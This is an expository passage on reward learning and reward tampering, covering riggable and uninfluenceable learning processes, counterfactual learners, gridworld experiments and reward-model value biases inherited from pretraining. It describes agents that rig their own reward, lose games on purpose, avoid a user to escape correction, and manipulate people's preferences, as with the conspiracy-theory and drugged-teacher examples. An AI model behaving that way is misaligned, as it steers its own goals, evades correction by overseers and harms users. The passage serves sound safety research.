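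Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested comparing an uninfluenceable process to a treatment that has no effect on any individual, and an unriggable one to a treatment that has no effect on average. Asking the father instead of the mother changes the child's reward from banker to doctor in BD and from doctor to banker in DB, so the changes cancel out on average.

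With split parents, the child already knows both answers, so asking only selects a reward function.

If the child must ask exactly one parent, the same reasoning applies to every other prior. The process is uninfluenceable exactly when BD and DB both have probability zero, and unriggable exactly when they have the same probability. Riggability is a matter of degree. For example, if BB and DD each have probability 0.45, BD has 0.06 and DB has 0.04, the mother says "banker" with probability 0.51 and the father with probability 0.49. The process is then riggable, but the child gains only 0.18 by asking the mother.

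### Winning by losing

An unriggable process can still let a learner reverse its goal. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or as black. Normally the agent's reward is 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, however, it can swap the reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins.

The agent gets the reward function for a white win half the time whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. Swapping changes only which side the agent is playing when it gets each reward function. Suppose the agent would win half its games if it tried to win, and would lose 99 per cent of them if it tried to lose. Ignoring draws, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99, so it swaps and then plays as badly as it can.

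### Giving up every reward

A learner with a riggable process may choose an action that is worse than another under every candidate reward function. Suppose the mother would answer "banker", the father would answer "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child gets 10 − 1 = 9 if it asks the mother and 1 if it asks the father, so it asks the mother. But asking the father is better under both the banker reward (10 instead of 9) and the doctor reward (1 instead of 0). The child would still ask the mother at any penalty below 9.

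One policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* to another if, under every candidate reward function, its best possible outcome is worse than the other's worst. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process is one relabelling away from this. A relabelling replaces the candidate reward functions with others and leaves the rest of the process alone. Their construction finds two actions that lead to different expected means, then chooses new rewards under which one action is always worse by 1. For the child with split parents, it gives:

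| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| New banker reward | 1 | 2 |
| New doctor reward | −1 | 0 |
| What the child receives | 1, under the banker reward | 0, under the doctor reward |

The child asks the mother, although asking the father is better in both of the first two rows. The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable learner makes this kind of sacrifice with its actual rewards. For example, if there were no penalty for asking the mother, the original child would give up nothing.

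They also state the reverse, that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. This is true for the child's two reward functions, and in general if the mean reward determines the probability of each candidate. Without that condition it can fail. Suppose a learner goes left or right and then sees a coin land, and the two together settle its reward function:

| | Left, heads | Left, tails | Right, heads | Right, tails |
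|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 2 | 2 | 1 | −11 |
| R₂ | 2 | 2 | −11 | 1 |
| R₃ | −4 | 8 | −5 | −5 |
| R₄ | 8 | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| Reward function adopted | R₃ | R₄ | R₁ | R₂ |

This process is unriggable, since R₁ and R₂ have the same average as R₃ and R₄ in every column. All four reward functions rank both left-hand outcomes above both right-hand ones. Yet the learner receives −4 if it goes left and 1 if it goes right, so it goes right. To rule this out, the definition would have to require the expected probability of every reward function to stay fixed, as well as the mean. Uninfluenceable processes already meet this requirement.

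### Learning what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can find out what the envelope contains but can't change it. If we tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write its own reward. We can prevent this by telling it to maximise the reward that *would have been* in the envelope if we had never turned it on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from its own message about what would otherwise have been there.

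In general, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and asks which reward function the original process would have produced if the learner had followed it:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h).

This is the kind of rule η that the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires. The learner combines η with its posterior over environments and can follow a policy other than π₀.

If the child's default policy is to ask the mother, the correct reward is banker in BB and BD, and doctor in DB and DD. The father's answer then matters only as evidence of what the mother would say. It reveals her answer if the parents always agree, and gives no information if their answers are independent. If the parents agree 80 per cent of the time and each answer is equally likely, the father is like an ordinary adviser who is right with probability 0.8.

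### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues compare the original process with the counterfactual one by putting the child on a grid four squares wide and three high. The money is one square above the starting point, the stethoscope one below, the father one to the west and the mother two to the east. The child loses 0.1 in reward each turn, and the episode ends when it reaches an object or walks into a wall. If it has asked neither parent, the original process gives the two reward functions equal probability.

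The *standard* learner uses the original process. The *counterfactual* learner has a default policy of walking east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into the wall, so its correct reward is the one the mother would name. Both learn by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each situation. There are 36 situations, one for each combination of 12 squares and three states of belief (banker, doctor or evenly split). Episodes last at most ten turns, the exploration rate is 0.1, and each setting was run 1,000 times.

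The table gives the values of the best policies. "True reward" means reward under the function that the mother would name.

| Prior | Standard learner | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split parents | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both certain to say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
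| Independent parents | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer | 5.0 |
| Agreeing parents | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 |

With split parents, the standard learner already knows that the mother will say "banker", but it adopts the banker reward only if it hears her say so. It therefore spends four extra turns on a conversation that gives it no information. Going straight to the money would have scored 0.4 higher under both reward functions, so this is a sacrifice with certainty.

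When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the standard learner avoids them. Until it asks, the money is worth 5 to it. If it asked the father, it would have to fetch the stethoscope and would end up with 0.7. It estimates the value of asking at −4.2.

With independent parents, the standard learner goes to the father because he is closer. Half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the learner then fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3. The counterfactual learner walks further and expects slightly less reward than the standard learner does, but its expectation is accurate.

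When the parents agree, the two learners end up with the same policy. The learners have the same prior and differ only in their learning processes, and that difference disappears in this case because either parent's answer reveals the other's. This result is therefore not an example of learners with different priors coming to agree.

The 2.45 for independent parents depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the default policy were to ask the father and his answer counted as correct, both learners would ask him and earn 5.2. But the standard learner can still fail under this change when the parents' answers are certain. With split parents and the father as the authority, it would visit the mother, take the money and earn −0.5, while the counterfactual learner would take the stethoscope and earn 0.9.

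The even split for a child that asks nobody matters too. Even if the parents always agree, the process is riggable unless the probabilities after skipping them match the child's prior. Suppose learner A expects both parents to say "banker" with probability 0.9, and B expects it with probability 0.2. The table shows what each expects from taking the money at once and from asking the father first:

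| If the child asks nobody | A, without asking | A, asking | B, without asking | B, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is split evenly | 4.9 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| It keeps its prior | 8.9 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

With the even split, A asks to raise its probability of the banker reward, and B avoids asking so as not to lower its own. If they keep their priors instead, the process is uninfluenceable. A then goes straight for the money without asking, while B asks because the answer is useful.

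### What counterfactual learning costs

A counterfactual learner needs a default policy, which somebody has to choose. The formula guarantees that the learner can't influence its reward, but the same is true of the rule "do the opposite of what the mother would have said" and of a process that never learns anything. The learner also has to predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following, which requires a good model of the people involved.

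A process that learns from what the mother would have said under the default policy is also hard to correct. If she would have said "banker" but later has good reason to say "doctor", her new answer doesn't count. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

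Their appendix gives another repair, which adds a correction to the learned reward to make the process unriggable. Suppose the mother always says "banker", the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and the default is to ask the mother. The expected mean must then equal the banker reward even if the child asks the father. The correction therefore adds half the banker reward and subtracts half the doctor reward after either of his answers. If he says "banker", the money is worth 15 and the stethoscope −0.5. If he says "doctor", they are worth 5 and 0.5. The child takes the money whatever he says, and after "banker" it treats the stethoscope as harmful, although neither original reward function gave the stethoscope a negative value.

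Koen Holtman objects to the whole approach in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*. Suppose an agent's reward is the amount its human teacher smiles, and the agent is certain of this reward whatever happens. Its learning process is uninfluenceable, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Holtman concludes that this mathematical route is probably a dead end without constraints that treat the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment. The example shows that uninfluenceability protects only the choice of reward function. It doesn't protect the teacher from an agent that has learned a bad one, although a riggable process wouldn't either.

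### Whether there is a fact to discover

In an uninfluenceable process, each environment fixes the probabilities of the reward functions, whatever the learner does. Human values may not work this way. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction constructs people's preferences as well as revealing them, so an AI system helps produce the signals it is meant to follow. A teenager who works at a hospital for a summer may come to want a career in medicine, but might have come to want one in banking after a summer at a bank. If the learner arranges the job, there may be no earlier fact about the right career for it to discover.

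The teenager's dispositions exist beforehand and could be treated as part of the environment, but they only determine what the teenager would want after each summer. This resembles BD, where the answer depends on whom the child asks, and an uninfluenceable process has to assign that environment a single set of probabilities. The designer can use a default policy to supply them, but is then deciding which version of the person counts.

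*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this decision in a model where a person's reward function can change over time and the AI can influence the change. In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure at 100. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three turns, because two later ratings of 100 outweigh the first −100.

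Two of the eight objectives they compare are close to counterfactual learning. Under the first, the AI judges everything by the person's initial reward function. This protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he starts out believing them, the AI keeps him believing them even when he begins to have doubts. The second uses the reward functions the person would have had at each time if the AI had done nothing. This allows for natural changes of mind, but forgoes the AI's help in developing better values than the person would have reached alone.

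Neither objective prevents the AI from changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it without encouragement. If he became a poet, he would hate it and rate his life at −10 per turn. Without the AI he would keep the ambition, so an AI maximising either objective would push him into poetry. The AI can't influence the reward function it maximises, but maximising it still changes what Derek wants and leaves him miserable.

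Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their most careful proposal permits a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. For Bob, the only such policy is to do nothing. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence seems welcome, so the formal model alone may not determine which of Bob's reward functions should count.

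## When steering cannot be told apart from learning

In the gridworld, the child that expected its parents to agree and the child that expected independent answers both walked to the father and did as he said. Only the first was learning a fact about its career, because the second would have got a different career half the time if it had asked the mother. The formula for a policy's value explains why the two behave the same.

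### Same predictions, same policy

If we write r(h) for Σ_R P(R | h) R(h), the reward that a learner credits itself with after the complete history h, the value formula shortens to

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) r(h).

The learning process fixes r(h). The probability of the history is a product over turns:

P(h | π) = Π_i P(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, π) × P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ).

Here aᵢ and oᵢ are the action and observation on turn i, and hᵢ₋₁ is the history before it. The policy supplies the first factor. The second is the learner's *predictive probability* for the next observation, averaged over all the environments it considers possible, and this is the only place where the prior enters. It follows that:

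*For a fixed learning process, priors with the same predictive probabilities give every policy the same value, and therefore have the same optimal policies.*

The prior in this statement is over environments, such as what each parent would say. Learners A and B differ in their prior over reward functions. That prior helps determine P(R | h), so it is part of the learning process, and the statement does not apply to A and B.

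Suppose the child can ask only one parent, and the first answer settles its reward function. Three very different priors then give the same predictions:

| Prior | BB | BD | DB | DD | Chance that either parent says "banker" | Chance that the choice of parent matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing parents | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Independent parents | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
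| Opposed parents | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

In all three rows the child expects 5.5 from asking either parent. If one parent is closer, it goes to that one.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A child that expects "banker" from each parent with probability 0.7 is also indifferent between them, although its predictions are different and it expects 7.3. Predictions can also differ about something that has no effect on the reward. If the child could then ask the other parent, the three priors would give different predictions for the second answer, but the first answer would already have determined the reward.

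The chess agent that swaps its reward and then loses on purpose has a counterpart whose learning process is uninfluenceable. The counterpart's reward is fixed from the start, with an even chance that it is for a white win or for a black win. This agent plays the side whose win is rewarded unless it presses its button, which makes it play the other side. It sees the same coin tosses with the same probabilities as the first agent, so it also presses the button and plays as badly as it can. An uninfluenceable learning process therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will play chess well.

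### Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable twin

Armstrong and colleagues prove a general result of this type. For any unriggable process there is another process, with its own set of environments and its own prior, such that:

- the predictive probabilities are the same after every history and action;
- the posterior mean reward e(h) is the same after every history;
- the second process is uninfluenceable.

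The two processes then give every policy the same value, so they lead to the same behaviour.

The proof starts from the fact that an unriggable mean is a martingale whatever the learner does. This means that τ, the change in the mean that an observation causes, averages to zero for every action.

The next step is to replace the original environments with deterministic ones. A deterministic environment is a complete list of observations, one for each sequence of actions the learner could take. The new prior assigns each list a probability by multiplying the original predictive probabilities of all its entries. This leaves the predictions unchanged but makes what happens on one branch independent of what would have happened on another.

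Each list then gets a single reward function, which is the starting mean plus the changes τ for every entry, including answers to questions the learner never asks. After a real history, the learner knows the changes on the branch it took. The changes on all other branches still average to zero, so the new mean is the starting mean plus the changes along the actual branch, which is e(h), as required. This step fails for a riggable process because the changes don't average to zero for every action.

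With independent parents, the starting mean is half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward. Hearing "banker" adds half the banker reward and subtracts half the doctor reward, and hearing "doctor" does the reverse. Adding the changes for both parents gives the twin's reward functions:

| Environment | Twin's reward function | Money | Stethoscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor | 15 | −0.5 |
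| BD or DB | 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor | 5 | 0.5 |
| DD | 3/2 doctor − 1/2 banker | −5 | 1.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the environment is BB or BD with equal probability. The money is then worth (15 + 5)/2 = 10 on average and the stethoscope is worth (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0, the same values as in the banker reward. If the father says "doctor", the environment is BD or DD. The money is then worth 0 on average and the stethoscope 1, as in the doctor reward.

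Armstrong and colleagues give a second twin for the same child. Its reward is twice the banker reward in BB, twice the doctor reward in DD and zero in the other two environments. Both twins behave like the original child while only one parent can answer, but the first would behave differently if it could ask the other parent too. After hearing "doctor", the first twin expects a reward of 1 from the stethoscope. It would learn from the other parent's answer whether the money is worth 5 or the stethoscope is worth 1.5, so its expected reward would rise to 3.25 and it would give up as much as 2.25 to hear that answer. The second twin and the original child would give up nothing for it.

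So a twin matches only in the interaction it was built for, and the construction grows quickly as that interaction gets longer. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 4 deterministic environments for one turn, 64 for two turns and 16,384 for three.

The twin's prior may also have to include impossible environments. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, the parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer will count, and it then sees both. The process is still unriggable if the parents answer independently. But the child finds out which environment it is in, so the mixed rewards can no longer average out. In BD it must end up with the banker reward if it chose the mother and the doctor reward if it chose the father. The theorem still provides a twin, by adding twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what is already on the paper.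 Each of the sixteen environments has probability 1/16, so the twin is 75 per cent sure that its choice can affect the past.

This makes the theorem less reassuring in practice. A designer could call a process harmless because it has an uninfluenceable description, but that description may contradict what the designer knows about the order of events. A learner that held the twin's beliefs might also act on them in other situations.

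*Uninfluenceable learning agents* defines a process as uninfluenceable if, in some "counterfactually equivalent" environment, the reward depends only on the initial state, so the definition itself allows redescription. Independent parents qualify if equivalence requires only that the same actions lead to the same observations with the same probabilities, because agreeing parents are then equivalent to them, but they don't qualify if the environments must also match in what the other parent *would have* said.

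### What behaviour leaves hidden

The theorem provides no twin for riggable processes, but one still can't identify them from behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues remark that one can't deduce from r whether a process is riggable, so they assess learning processes rather than the resulting reward or behaviour.

For any learner, riggable or not, we can build a second one that is certain from the start that r is its reward function. The second learner never learns anything about its reward and so can't steer it. Yet every history gives both learners the same reward, so they rank all policies the same way, whatever they believe about the environment.

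The child with split parents walks to the mother to hear the answer it already expects, "banker". A second child has a fixed goal that includes the conversation. Money is worth 10 to it with the mother's approval and less without, so it also walks to the mother. No experiment on the children's behaviour in this world would show which one is rigging its reward and which one wants her approval.

This double matches the original only in how it scores what actually happened. The theorem's twin also matches it in e(h), which covers how the learner would score every other outcome.

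Any test for steering must therefore start with some knowledge of the learning process, for example from the learner's code or from how its designers trained it.

### Evidence about the parents

Suppose we know that the first answer determines the child's reward function, but we don't know how the two parents' answers are related. We can test this directly by asking both parents in each family. If the parents in one family disagree, that rules out the prior that parents always agree. Each family whose parents agree doubles the odds that parents always agree rather than answer independently, so ten such families in a row multiply the odds by 1,024. The test works only if the second parent ignores the first parent's answer.

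Asking one parent in each family can't show how often the choice of parent changes the answer, however many families take part. Carey compares the problem with medical treatments. A trial that gives each patient either the drug or a placebo shows the average effect, but not what would have happened to any one patient on the other treatment. If mothers say "banker" 70 per cent of the time and fathers 40 per cent, the choice of parent must matter in at least 30 per cent of families, and it could matter in up to 90 per cent. If both figures are 50 per cent, the share could be anything from none to all, so equal averages don't show that the choice has no influence.

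Extra information can also reveal what the child believes. Suppose that before choosing a parent, the child overhears a remark that predicts the mother's answer with 80 per cent accuracy. The table shows what it then expects from each parent:

| Remark suggests | Prior | Asking the mother | Asking the father |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banker" | Agreeing | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| "Banker" | Independent | 8.2 | 5.5 |
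| "Doctor" | Agreeing | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| "Doctor" | Independent | 2.8 | 5.5 |

The child with the agreeing-parents prior has no reason to prefer either parent. The other child now goes to the mother after the first remark and to the father after the second. That child's process had been unriggable only because BD and DB were equally likely, and after either remark they no longer are.

The second child would even give up some reward to overhear the remark. It expects (8.2 + 5.5)/2 = 6.85 if it hears the remark first and 5.5 if it doesn't, so the remark is worth 1.35 to it. The first child expects (8.2 + 2.8)/2 = 5.5 either way, so the remark is worth nothing to it. A designer who knows the learning process could therefore offer such hints and see whether the learner wants them. Almost any news about one parent alone makes an unriggable but influenceable process riggable. This doesn't happen when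 the parents share an opinion, because news about one is then equally news about the other.

### The causal account

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the problem with *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose nodes stand for the agent's decisions, its rewards and other quantities, and whose arrows stand for possible causal effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to more reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a chain does not guarantee the incentive, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

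For the child, the natural diagram runs from the choice of parent to the answer, then to the reward function, and then to the final reward. This chain holds under all three priors in the first table. When the parents agree, we can redraw the diagram so that their shared opinion determines the reward function and the choice of parent affects only what the child knows. The new diagram is legitimate only if the parents do share an opinion. It makes that assumption visible, but we have to know independently that the assumption is true.

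Armstrong compared the two formalisms and found that they translate into each other. Everitt and colleagues split each observation into data, which inform the learner about the reward function, and states, which the reward function scores. They also include the user's true reward function as a separate quantity, which is part of the environment from the agent's point of view.

Everitt and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" more loosely, for a process whose *expected* output is the same whatever the agent does. Taken literally, that describes an unriggable process, and it would include the child with independent parents. However, the two designs they recommend under this name, the counterfactual learner and *direct learning*, do meet the stricter definition. Direct learning treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it.

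They compare several designs in a gridworld where the task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks instead. Visiting the user's square corrects it, and two other squares let the agent itself change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
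| Its present reward function, allowing for how later changes would alter its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its present reward function, ignoring the effect of later changes | Doesn't avoid the user, gets corrected and collects diamonds |
| The intended reward function, learned from the user | Visits the user as soon as possible and collects diamonds |
| The reward function it would have had under a safe default policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

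The last three agents end up collecting diamonds, but they would respond differently to an unexpected correction. The agent that ignores the effect of later changes would follow the new reward function. The direct learner would disregard a correction it judged uninformative, and the counterfactual learner might disregard the correction as it disregards a mother's change of mind.

Direct learning also depends heavily on the prior and the answer model. The agent never observes the intended reward function and can't check from its own data how that function produces feedback, so the designer has to specify the relationship. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual assumption of a Boltzmann-rational user doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with. The counterfactual learner avoids this problem if it can learn how the reward function changes in practice, and if those mechanisms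 would work the same way under the default policy.

Even a direct learner can have an incentive to influence the user. Under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions, its only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative, but forcefully interrogating the user might do that. Holtman's agent that drugs its teacher passes the algebraic tests. However, a diagram with a node for the teacher's state of mind would show the problem as a chain from the agent's action through that state to the reward.

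### When the person changes

So far, the learner's idea of the reward has changed while the parents' opinions have stayed fixed. Carroll and colleagues define influence for people whose own reward functions change. The AI's policy influences a person if the distribution of reward functions the person goes through under that policy differs from the distribution if the AI did nothing. If no policy makes the two differ, they call the reward uninfluenceable.

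This is a third meaning of the word. Applied to the reward function the child adopts, with asking the mother as the default, the criteria compare as follows:

| Criterion | Agreeing parents | Independent parents | Split parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each environment fixes the reward function's probabilities (uninfluenceable, for Armstrong and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| The expected reward function is the same for every policy (unriggable) | Yes | Yes | No |
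| Each reward function is equally likely under every policy as under the default (uninfluenceable, for Carroll and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |

Carroll and colleagues' definition therefore also misses changes that cancel out across cases. It is broader than the causal definition in another respect, because it includes side effects. Suppose an AI earns reward only for behaving unpredictably, and its random behaviour changes what people want. This change is not a means to its reward, so there is no incentive to cause it under the causal definition. Carroll and colleagues still count it as an incentive for influence, because every optimal policy has that effect.

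A short test can miss influence that would appear in a longer interaction. In the conspiracy example, an AI optimised for two-turn conversations leaves Bob alone, but one optimised for the same objective over three turns makes him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't change back after switching from one to the other. If the average reward per turn is higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, influencing the person is always optimal over a long enough horizon.

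Shortening the planning horizon does not reliably prevent steering, because some influence increases reward only in the short run. In one clickbait example, a recommender that plans one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the loss of trust and holds back.

Even complete knowledge of how a person would change may not show whether the influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe another case with the same mathematics as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. If it is right to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, no rule based only on the mathematics can be right about both. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, but they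 doubt that designers could elicit all the relevant facts from people and express them as rewards.

Later work has looked for ways to limit influence without ruling it out. *Constructive Alignment* proposes an influence budget. The budget measures how far a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy move from those under a baseline policy, and caps both the shift in any single step and the total over time. Other work has moved beyond the single user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies how the strength of alignment across a whole population interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social networks and differences between people.

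Such a budget would catch an AI that pushes everyone towards banking. But because it compares *expected* preferences, it can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose children ask their mothers in the baseline, and an AI sends them to their fathers instead. If the parents' answers are independent and evenly split, half the children end up with a different career, yet the AI has used none of its budget.

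## Language-model reward models trained on the same preferences

The question about learners A and B also arises for language models, on a much larger scale. Developers often train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers, on people's comparisons of answers. Two reward models can be trained on the same comparisons with the same settings and differ only in the language model they started from. Experiments on such pairs show how much the starting model still influences the reward model after training.

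### From comparisons to a score

A person sees a prompt x and two answers to it, and picks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual design of a reward model r(x, y): a copy of a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training assumes the *Bradley-Terry model* of how people choose:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

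This is Boltzmann noise with β = 1. Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss is 0.69 if both answers have the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It also warns that real choices reflect fatigue, unclear instructions and disagreement about values, which the model leaves out.

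As with other comparisons between actions, adding a constant C(x) to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. It doesn't affect the policy either, since a language model chooses its answer but not the prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the constant matters only when developers combine several reward models. If developers use the lowest score for each answer, for example, that score will never come from a model whose scores for the prompt are all 100 points too high. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty that pushes the sum of the scores in each pair towards zero.

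The agreement condition implies that, if the Bradley-Terry model were correct, unlimited comparisons of all possible answers would lead every learner whose prior allows the truth to the same policy. But real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. The scores of the rest depend on how the network generalises, which the starting model affects.

### In what sense the starting model is a prior

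A pretrained language model has already learned from text which words and ideas go together. Many reward functions fit the same preference comparisons, and the starting model influences which one training produces. More comparisons usually weaken this influence, much as more evidence outweighs a prior.

Training a reward model only partly resembles Bayesian updating. The starting model is a single network, not a set of probabilities, so it doesn't specify how much evidence it should take to change each score. Bayes' rule counts each comparison once and gives the same posterior whatever the order of the data, whereas the result of training depends on the size of the steps, when training stops and how often it repeats the data. The merging theorems therefore don't guarantee that two reward models will come to agree.

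Eisenstein and colleagues showed that even chance differences in pretraining can change which answer a reward model rates highest. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each copy for each task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But on both tasks that used human comparisons, two reward models from different pretraining runs rated a different answer highest among 16 new ones more than half the time.

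The choice of starting model can also affect accuracy. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues trained reward models from 40 language models on the same small preference dataset. Replacing the usual choice, Meta's Llama 3, with the best model of similar size improved the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by 3 to 14 per cent.

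### Ten public reward models

An accuracy score doesn't show which values a reward model favours. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a direct way to find out. Each reward model was given the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every *token* (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. One developer's Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, while the same developer's Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest.

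That study gave only weak statistical evidence that the starting model was responsible. On its own, the choice of starting model was clearly associated with how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens, but it explained little beyond what their positions on RewardBench already explained.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They put 54 versions of the question to ten leading public reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. They classified the answers with a dictionary that psychologists had developed for two broad kinds of value. *Agency* words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and *communion* words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

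When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect was medium-sized, with the groups' averages differing by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

These differences are relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

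Christian and colleagues also tested words from five moral categories. As answers to a question about the best thing, words about authority and fairness ranked higher with Llama-based models, while words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher with Gemma-based ones. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a general tendency to score those words highly more than a difference in values.

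The agency and communion pattern was already present in the language models themselves. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns, and found the same split before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. They then compared all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, using a measure that gives more weight to words the models are likely to produce. In every pairing, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

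### The same data and settings

Public reward models can also differ in their training data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, loss and settings for both. They used up to 106,000 comparisons from a public collection called Unified Feedback, or all 77,000 from another called Skywork, and went through the data twice.

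With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". After that, the rankings stabilised and a gap remained.

| Comparisons | Starting models | Difference in agency and communion rankings at the end |
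|---|---|---|
| 13,000 to 53,000, Unified Feedback | Llama and Gemma | Remained, though more data helped |
| 77,000, Skywork | Llama and Gemma | Smaller than at the start, but remained |
| 106,000, Unified Feedback | Llama and Gemma | Mitigated |
| 106,000, Unified Feedback | Qwen and either of the others | Remained |
| 632,000 from mixed sources, then Skywork | Llama and Gemma, with a different regulariser | Remained |

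Christian and colleagues conclude that it took at least about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. This isn't a general threshold. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and on the Skywork data their gap didn't narrow at all.

The reward models in the last row came from other researchers, who had added a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that keeps the network able to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this term may also have preserved the starting model's biases, but they didn't test its effect separately, so the last row doesn't show that 632,000 comparisons are too few. They also didn't train on the full Unified Feedback collection of about 850,000 comparisons, which could have shown whether the Qwen gap eventually closes under the ordinary loss.

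They list further limits. Their search covers only one-word answers, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in longer ones. They followed only two kinds of value through training, and a reward model may need more data to lose its biases in many dimensions at once. Their own reward models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, though the public ones had up to 27 billion.

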